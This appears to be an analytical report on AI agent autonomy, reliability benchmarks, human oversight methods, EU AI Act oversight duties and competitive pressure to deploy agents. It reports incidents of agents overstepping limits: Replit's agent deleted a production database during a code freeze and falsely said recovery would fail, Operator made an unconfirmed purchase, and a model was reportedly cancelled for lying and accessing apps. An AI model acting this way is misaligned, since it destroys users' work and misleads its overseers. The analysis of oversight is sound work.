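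Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks. Users who have turned approvals off also have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve every action can refuse one without interrupting.

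Autonomy also grew steadily, without sudden jumps when new models came out. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The steady growth suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and trying more ambitious work, as well as benefiting from better models.

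Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar arguments. All three companies sell AI, so they gain if customers use it for more work. If they are right, users were limiting autonomy at the start of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that user demand was pushing developers to provide more of it.

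It is also unclear how far the finding applies outside programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's service for developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic says people may come to trust agents more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking the work can take much more effort.

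A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, excluding those that ran without a user taking part. Users wanted an agent that could carry out their plans, but they mostly did the planning themselves, making about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

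People who knew more about a task also delegated more of it. An instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Anthropic could verify success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Expertise meant knowledge of the task's subject, so an accountant who had never written code could count as an expert when building a bookkeeping tool.

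Claude Code is questionable evidence of demand for autopilots because its users gave the agent more freedom as they became better able to direct it and catch its mistakes. An autopilot gives the agent the most freedom, but its customers may have neither skill. For example, a business owner might buy an autopilot to close the books each month because they don't know accounting. That owner may well want to hand over everything, but is less likely to notice the agent's mistakes.

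In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans, so the agent works without step-by-step approval unless users choose a different setting (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic said this let the agent work for longer and helped customers finish more. Many users probably welcomed the change, but a high rate of automatic approval since then no longer shows that users chose it.

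## How dependable were agents when they were sold as autonomous?

An agent that completes a task once may fail at the same task the next time. Reliability means behaving correctly and consistently over repeated and varied runs, so a product demonstration is weak evidence of it. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time. A founder who tries it five times and shows investors the best attempt will almost certainly show them a success, but a customer who needs the task done correctly five days in a row has only a 33% chance of getting that.

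The same agent can be reliable enough to sell as an assistant but not as an autopilot, because an assistant's user can notice a bad run and start again, while an autopilot's customer may see only the result.

### How errors add up

An agent works through a task in steps, such as finding an invoice, reading the amount and entering it in the accounts. If every step has to succeed, the chance of completing the task is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. An agent that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time.

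| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, that the agent never repairs a mistake, and that an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely. These assumptions often don't hold in actual work. For instance, one miscategorized expense makes a company's books slightly wrong but not useless.

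Agents are much more dependable when they can repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent with 95% success per step checks its work, catches 80% of its errors and retries those steps once. It misses errors in 1% of steps, and its second attempt fails in another 0.2%. With 98.8% of steps now correct, it completes the 20-step task 79% of the time instead of 36%. If it catches only half its errors, the figure is 59%, so checking the work well matters as much as doing it well. The agent can also retry only steps it can undo, which excludes a payment it has already sent.

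*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent recovering from a failed search. The researchers work at Surge AI, which builds simulated workplaces for training and testing models. They had models handle 150 customer-support tasks for an imaginary computer-parts shop with no human help. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. Several models searched for the brand, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

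Checking helps less when the agent has misunderstood the request. To help the shop find an account, another customer wrote that the name on it "should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name. An agent that rereads its work with the same misunderstanding will approve it. In December 2025, the best model in the test still failed about 40% of the tasks. Surge gains if AI companies think their models need more training, but the examples are ordinary office mistakes that a support employee would probably avoid.

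An agent can complete more tasks than the simple calculation predicts if its errors are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose it makes no mistakes on half of its 20-step tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 95% per step, but it completes 56% of the tasks. A customer who could tell the two halves apart in advance could let the agent work alone on the first and give the second to people. When Answer.AI's team tried Devin, they could find no pattern that predicted which tasks it would complete.

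### Measuring reliability separately

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks completed, usually from a single run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from that share. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and divided reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
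- Robustness is whether it still works when someone rewords the instruction, a tool fails or the data arrives in a different format.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is less confident about the tasks it gets wrong.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as by issuing an incorrect refund, and how much harm that does.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random.

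The score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1 because its outcome is completely predictable.

Over 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little even though the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled a broken tool well but did worse when someone phrased the same request differently, which real customers do constantly.

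Agents could still have failed less often in 2026 than in 2024. An agent whose success rate rises from 60% to 90% fails a quarter as often, even if it is no better at predicting its failures. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score so that a good average would not hide rare disasters. Safety had clearly improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service test, although incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The study covers two sets of tasks with one agent design for each, and companies have since released better models.

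The results on predictability matter most for a vendor that wants people to review only the tasks its agent is unsure about. In customer service, the agents' confidence had generally become a better guide to whether they would fail. On GAIA it had not improved noticeably, and for some of the latest models it had become worse. Selective review is therefore a more promising plan for routine support requests than for open-ended research.

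Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that completes 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This is consistent with coding agents selling well while programmers were still correcting them.

### How builders made agents dependable

In 2025, companies made agents work mostly by limiting what the agents could do alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses that described agents in regular use or on trial.

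Of the 60 respondents who gave a number of steps, 68% said their agent ran at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. An agent with 95% success per step has a 60% chance of completing ten steps without an error, and a person who corrects it then stops errors from building up further. Research prototypes ran for many more steps, so builders knew how to make agents run longer but chose shorter runs for products that people depended on.

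Among 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on human evaluation. About half used another AI model as a judge, but every interviewed team that did so also had people review some of the results. Reliability was the biggest development challenge. When respondents named their top priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 3% chose governance.

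Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used workflows that they had largely laid out in advance. One healthcare agent, for example, helped clinicians get insurance approval by always checking coverage first, then medical necessity, then risks. Another investigated software failures but could only write a report for engineers, not change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment, with strict tests before anything left it. Several teams used their agents for internal tasks first, where errors did less damage and an expert was close by.

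More than a year after Cognition advertised Devin as fully autonomous, builders were still stopping most agents within ten steps. But these builders weren't necessarily the companies making such claims. Just over half of the agents in the survey served the builder's own employees, and companies have no need to exaggerate the autonomy of agents they build for themselves. The sample also leaned toward the researchers' professional contacts. Some startups may have sold much more autonomous agents than the typical respondent built. Pan and colleagues don't compare venture-funded companies with others, which would have been a better test of investors' influence.

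The study helps explain why agents became autonomous in some kinds of work before others. A coding agent can test its work within minutes, but the insurance agent's team learned about some mistakes only when a patient's approval was delayed or someone lost money. Agents improve faster when errors show up quickly, whoever finances them. Investors measured the opportunity by the size of an occupation's payroll, which doesn't affect how quickly anyone can spot a mistake.

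Better models didn't automatically make agents dependable either. Some teams found that a new model broke a workflow they had built around the old one, and they kept both running. A startup that promises its investors steadily less human work may therefore need people to do extra checking for a while after each upgrade.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The most relevant test for a buyer who plans to replace a human worker is whether an agent can complete an entire paid project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans, data analysis and web games. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost $633 on average. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

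The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. It was one of the two commercial products that Feng and colleagues had placed at L4 a few months earlier. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted files in nearly 18%. One client asked for an eight-minute video and got eight seconds, a failure that a customer would notice immediately but only after paying for the attempt.

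| Date | Best agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest figure and also lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A buyer's results therefore depend heavily on which model a startup uses.

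Some of the early increase came from changes to the test. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents the researchers assembled had an hour for each project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later version with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized the work until it passed or the money ran out. But Manus was already a finished product, so its 2.5% is a reasonable guide to what a customer could buy at the time. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% came after these changes, and better models are the obvious explanation.

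At a 2.5% success rate, a buyer who replaced freelancers with an agent would get 97 or 98 unacceptable projects out of 100. At 41.3%, the buyer would get 59. That is a large improvement, but the agent is worth using only if the buyer keeps some people to check its work and redo the failures. Suppose each attempt costs $150, the spending limit that the Center for AI Safety set for Fable 5, and a person checks the result for $10. If the buyer hires a freelancer for $633 whenever the agent fails, a success rate of 41.3% lowers the average cost of a project to $532, while a rate of 2.5% raises it to $777. At the median project price of $200, trying the agent first would lose money even at the higher success rate, unless the smaller job also needed much less computing.

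A startup that sells the finished project for a fixed price would still need people to redo more than half of this kind of work, even with the best model available in November 2026.

The buyer can't save the $10 by having another AI check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On newer models it accepted far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted would therefore have disappointed a client. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but the model was malformed, which a checker could discover only by opening the 3D file.

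The index also provides a test of the error arithmetic. Agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer, whereas it should have fallen if errors simply accumulated. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. The hours a person needs are evidently a poor measure of how many difficult steps an agent faces, at least outside programming, so a buyer can't make an agent dependable just by giving it short jobs.

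The Remote Labor Index also covers only freelance projects, which lean strongly toward images, video and sound. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to a client or working in a team. On GDPval, a set of self-contained tasks from 44 occupations, the best model equaled or beat professionals 74% of the time in early 2026, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. Brand and Burnham argue that even high scores on such tests would not mean AI could replace a whole job, because an employee also has to work out what is needed, ask questions and follow company policy. They expect workers to spend more time delegating and checking.

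In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting about 65% of the requirements on average. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements can save an employee a lot of time, but someone still has to meet the rest. After Epoch tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as well, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) concluded that no model had met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

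These results are evidence that better models helped make agents more autonomous, since agents could do far more alone at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. But that improvement can't explain why startups were already selling autonomous workers in 2024 and 2025, when agents still needed constant supervision.

### When an agent broke something

A failed project wastes the buyer's time and money, but an agent with access to a company's live systems can also destroy finished work. In July 2025, during a 12-day experiment by SaaStr.AI founder Jason Lemkin, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

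According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Like the false statement about recovery, that answer is generated text, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports. Replit began automatically separating development databases from those holding live data, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and worked on a mode that let the agent plan but not change anything.

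Lemkin had asked for a human check, but only in an instruction, which the agent was able to ignore. If Replit's software had blocked every command that deleted live data until Lemkin approved it, the database would almost certainly have survived, because a request to delete it would have contradicted the freeze. Feng and colleagues had listed Replit's agent at L3, where the agent consults its user. The incident shows that this level guarantees little unless something outside the agent enforces the consultation.

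Even a confirmation step built into the product can fail. Rabanser and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking its user for the confirmation it was supposed to request. The engineer Vanlightly reports that in the summer of 2025 Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

These incidents show why an average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk, though they are too few to show how often agents do this kind of damage, and people delete databases too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose 49 failures out of 50 cost a vendor $5 each and the other costs $50,000. The average is about $1,005, but a vendor whose first 40 failures each cost $5 may well believe the average is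 $5. To that vendor, removing human review looks like an easy way to improve the margin.

The same survey treats recoverability, the ability to restore things after an error, as a separate part of reliability for agents that act on other systems. Replit's changes fit this approach. Keeping an agent away from live data protects the data even when the agent ignores an instruction, and a working backup limits the damage if that protection fails. Neither change requires a person to watch every step, so a vendor can add both without giving up much of the autonomy it is selling. They would not have helped with Operator's purchase, since restoring a database doesn't bring back money an agent has already spent.

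## What happened to human oversight?

Human oversight is a person's practical ability to understand what an agent does, check it, and stop or correct it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, finds the vendor and the amount, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system. An employee could oversee that agent in five ways:

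- Approving each step means that the agent stops before an action and waits for permission. Users of Anthropic's apps can choose which actions need this, so an agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before it sends an invitation.
- Approving a plan happens once, before the agent starts. Anthropic added a Plan Mode to Claude Code because users sometimes stopped paying attention when a task needed dozens of separate approvals.
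- Watching and interrupting lets the agent work until the person sees something wrong. This gets harder when the agent splits a task among several subagents that work at the same time.
- Reviewing finished work leaves the agent alone until the end, when the employee reads the expense report.
- Automated checks compare each action with limits that a person has set, such as a maximum amount for an expense, and block it or ask for help if it breaks them.

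An automated check is only useful if the agent can't ignore the limits it sets. Jason Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, and Replit's agent deleted the database despite it.

### When the product replaces the person who checks

An accountant who closes a company's books with an assistant can use all five forms of oversight. If the company's owner buys an autopilot instead, they may have the same controls but lack the accountant's training or time.

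| Form of oversight | Accountant with an assistant | Owner with an autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Can judge each entry | Would be doing the work they paid to avoid |
| Approving a plan | Can decide how to treat unusual items | Can set a deadline or a spending limit |
| Watching and interrupting | Can spot an error as it happens | Can press stop but has little reason to watch |
| Reviewing finished work | Can check the books against the records | Can notice a missing month but probably not a miscategorized expense |
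| Automated checks | Can set the rules and handle the exceptions | Mostly relies on rules the vendor wrote |

Vendors remove step approval first, because it requires the labor that the customer is paying to save. Plan approval and a stop button can stay, since they cost the vendor little, but the owner can use them only for decisions that don't require knowledge of accounting.

How finished work is reviewed depends on whether the vendor pays accountants to check the books before the owner sees them, and an owner can't easily tell whether it does.

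Automated checks are the form of oversight most likely to remain, because they cost little per task and don't need a person present. They can catch anything that a rule describes, such as a payment above a limit or accounts that don't balance, but they may miss errors that no rule covers, such as a restaurant bill recorded as office supplies.

Many owners couldn't check a human accountant's work either. Owners who outsource their bookkeeping already depend on the accounting firm's skill and reputation, so an autopilot takes away little of their own control. The bigger loss is the professional who checked the work and was accountable for it. Customers who outsource have already given up most of their oversight, which may be part of why Bek's advice to start with outsourced work makes commercial sense.

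### What 30 leading agents allowed

The AI Agent Index records what control the makers of 30 widely used agents gave their users as of December 31, 2025. Staufer and colleagues placed browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, at autonomy levels L4 to L5. Users had no easy way to steer Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent during a task. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. Five of the 30 products had a mode that let users watch critical actions live.

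Thirteen of the products were platforms on which companies build agents for their own office work. Employees had a lot of control while designing an agent, choosing what it could do and what would trigger it, such as a new email or a change in a database. Once deployed, the agent often ran at L3 to L5 with nobody involved in the task. Staufer and colleagues list six platforms where this happened, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise and IBM watsonx. HubSpot's Breeze required approval by default, but agents that started automatically could work in the background without it.

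Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, even though their agents acted on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some of the office platforms, a company's only options were to stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

Buyers also had little information about how much oversight an agent needed. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 products, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.

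Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and did not test the agents, so some of the stop controls and safety results they did not find may exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Still, an undocumented stop control may be of little more use than none to a customer who needs to stop an agent quickly.

The index provides little evidence about startups in particular. A product qualified if it drew heavy public interest, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several prominent industry groups. Most of the products come from large companies, and the index excludes agents built for a single trade. But it shows that running agents without a person was normal across the market. Microsoft, Google and IBM, which don't need venture capital, also sold agents that worked this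 way.

### Replacing approval with an automated check

Claude Code kept step approval as its default for longer than many of these products, until Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026. In auto mode, an automated check examines each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

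People still set some of the limits. The check is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address, and customers can add their own rules. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps.

Anthropic's main argument was that people weren't really checking, because users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful user would have approved nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a user might reject a safe plan that isn't what they had in mind. Still, users did push back when Claude Code asked them about something they could judge and cared about.

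Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89% of them.

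The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, and developers whose own databases were at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also designed the check, sells the product and published the result. But people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the check, and working on their own projects probably would not make that much difference.

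A stronger reservation is that the commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for an automated check to catch. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that on *AmPermBench*, a test that uses deliberately ambiguous requests, automated permission systems missed some cases in which an agent went beyond what it was allowed to do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

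### Weak prompts or commercial pressure?

One interpretation of the change is that Anthropic gave up very little, because step approval was already failing. Independent evidence supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. Some did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

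Even careful developers pay less attention to an agent's actions than to its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reading the code later doesn't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or open a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the code it delivers. The researchers recruited volunteers online, so the exact percentage may not hold for developers in general.

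The other interpretation is that companies had more to gain from replacing step approval than from improving it. The incident reports support this too. In 31 of them, the prompt lacked information users needed, typically showing a command but not what it would do to their files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Users might respond very differently to a warning that they were about to delete 4,000 files with no backup.

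Anthropic's experiment can't settle this because it compared the automated check with the existing prompts, not better ones. A clearer prompt, shown only for the riskiest few actions, might have done much better than 13.6%.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to remove the prompts. It reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may have adopted it first. A company that charges for usage also earns nothing while its agent waits for someone to click. Anthropic stopped charging customers on its individual and team plans for the extra computing that the check needs, so it was willing to pay something to get more people to use auto mode.

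But Anthropic also improved human approval by letting users approve a whole plan. Other approaches have made less progress in products. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* studies user-written rules, with the agent asking only when the rules don't settle a case. It cites Michael and Roesner, who analyzed 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approval and automated review they can't inspect.

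The weakness of step approval explains its disappearance better than commercial pressure does. Commercial pressure helps explain why companies replaced it with an automated check instead of better approval questions. Any seller of agents, venture-backed or not, would like them to spend less time waiting for approval. But a startup that pitches to labor budgets by promising to replace accountants also has no reason to design better approval questions for them.

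Developers seem to want control that doesn't demand constant attention. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for firm limits, visible actions or ways to undo them. Many developers also found supervision mentally demanding, although most said agents had reduced their workload. An automated check provides limits without adding to that strain, but it does much less to make an agent's actions visible or reversible.

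The case for auto mode also doesn't apply to autopilots. Removing step approval from Claude Code left another form of oversight in place. At Adobe, for instance, engineers still receive the agent's finished code for review. When a startup sells a finished set of books straight to the owner, no accountant checks them for mistakes. Anthropic did not measure how well accountants catch such mistakes, only how well people notice a dangerous command in the middle of other work.

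### The argument against full autonomy

Some researchers think companies should never remove human control entirely. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* in February 2025, as companies were starting to market agents heavily.

Mitchell and colleagues rate agents by how much of the program the model controls, whereas the L1 to L5 scale rates them by the user's role. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

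Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy changed an agent's benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. Greater autonomy could help or hurt efficiency, depending on how accurate the agent was. The risks to privacy, safety and security grew. Below the top level of autonomy, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level writes its own code, so it could get around that block in a way its developers never foresaw, and might override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues saw no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and preferred semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

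In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake.

Supporters of full autonomy have argued that it could correct for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people across most kinds of work, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such a system should still leave people some control. This reply works only if the benefits don't depend on giving up control, which Mitchell and colleagues mostly assume rather than show.

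Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of an L5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they make two exceptions. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. The other is work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. A developer could test for this second exception by comparing results with and without human involvement.

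The Claude Code experiment was close to such a test, and the testers did badly. They had only a line of code and a button, while the staff who caught the false missile alarm had a second source of information and good reason to doubt the first. The value of human control depends heavily on what the person knows, so "keep a human in the loop" is poor advice unless it also explains what that person will be able to see.

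Researchers who oppose full autonomy disagree about whether it could ever become acceptable. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (June 2025) criticizes an "autonomy-first" mindset and objects to fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings "at this stage of development", which leaves open the possibility of accepting them later. Agents have become much more dependable since then, which weakens an objection based on timing. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) oppose full autonomy at any stage because they think some of the dangers are permanent, including the danger that an AI system might replace the goal people gave it with a harmful one.

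Adewumi and colleagues were partly answering researchers who had defended full autonomy. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed fully autonomous AI, while acknowledging that such a system might meet its performance goals and still make wrong decisions. In 2022, Riesen made a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen did not say whose laws these were or how anyone would confirm that the weapons obeyed them.

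These arguments apply to fewer commercial products than their titles suggest. Adewumi and colleagues define a fully autonomous AI as one that sets its own objectives, which a bookkeeping agent doesn't do. Mitchell and colleagues would classify an agent that closes the books with a fixed set of accounting tools as semi-autonomous, even if no person ever looked at the result. They would place a coding agent that writes and runs programs much closer to the top of their scale, even if a programmer reviews everything it produces. A ban on fully autonomous agents, under either definition, would therefore not stop a startup from removing the accountant. Mitchell and colleagues' general argument that risks grow as users hand over control is more relevant.

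### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that can qualify, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone should get a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Routine bookkeeping and programming are not listed in Annex III, so the requirement would not apply to most of the agents discussed so far.

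The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. A provider can build them into the product or specify them for the customer to carry out. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

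- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The duty does not generally require a person to approve each step. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for police and border authorities.

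A company could therefore comply while selling a high-risk agent that works alone for hours, as long as someone who understands the agent can monitor, override and stop it. Prompts that people approve out of habit would be a weak defense, given the requirement on automation bias. The hardest case would be an autopilot whose customer knows nothing about the work. The customer could press the stop button but might never know when to, so the vendor would probably have to provide an expert.

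This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it that July. Under the amending law, it will start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. The reasons given in the law are late technical standards and guidance, delays in setting up national authorities, and the extra costs these would cause. Startups that removed human review between 2023 and 2026 did so before the duty applied to anyone.

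## Did competition push companies to deploy agents too early?

Suppose two companies are building rival bookkeeping agents that still make too many mistakes. Each can launch now or wait until its agent is reliable. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one launches early, it signs up customers first and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both launch early, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and both have unhappy customers.

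| What the company does | Its payoff if the rival waits | Its payoff if the rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 3 | 1 |
| Launches early | 4 | 2 |

A company does better by launching early whether it expects its rival to wait (it gets 4 instead of 3) or to launch (2 instead of 1). In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies launch early and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

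A penalty for launching an unreliable agent can lead both companies to wait. Launching early is worth 1 more than waiting, whatever the rival does, so waiting is the better choice if the expected penalty is above 1. The expected penalty is the loss from a failure multiplied by the chance that the company has to bear it. If the loss is 10 and the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is 2 and both companies wait. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is 0.5 and both launch.

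Much also depends on how valuable it is to be first. Startups can usually rent the same models as their rivals, and customers who outsource work can change suppliers fairly easily, so a lead may not last. If launching alone were worth only 2.5, a company that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. But if it expected the rival to launch, it would still launch, because launching would be worth 2 and waiting only 1. A rumor about a competitor's plans could then lead both to launch.

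### Signs of haste

Founders have little reason to admit that they launched an agent before it was ready, so most evidence of competitive pressure on them is indirect. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI as releasing models at "breakneck speed". The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned another for October. These dates suggest a race, but a company whose models were improving quickly might release them just as often without any competitors.

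The evidence about buyers is more direct. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Later that year, Sequoia Capital, one of Klarna's investors, said in its introduction to the podcast interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that every company it talked to now asked, "How do we get the Klarna customer support thing?" Sequoia also praised Klarna for shipping the product "in record time".

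Sequoia had a stake in making Klarna look impressive, but the remark suggests that Klarna's announcement made other companies want the same product within months. It doesn't show that they feared falling behind or that any of them bought an agent too soon.

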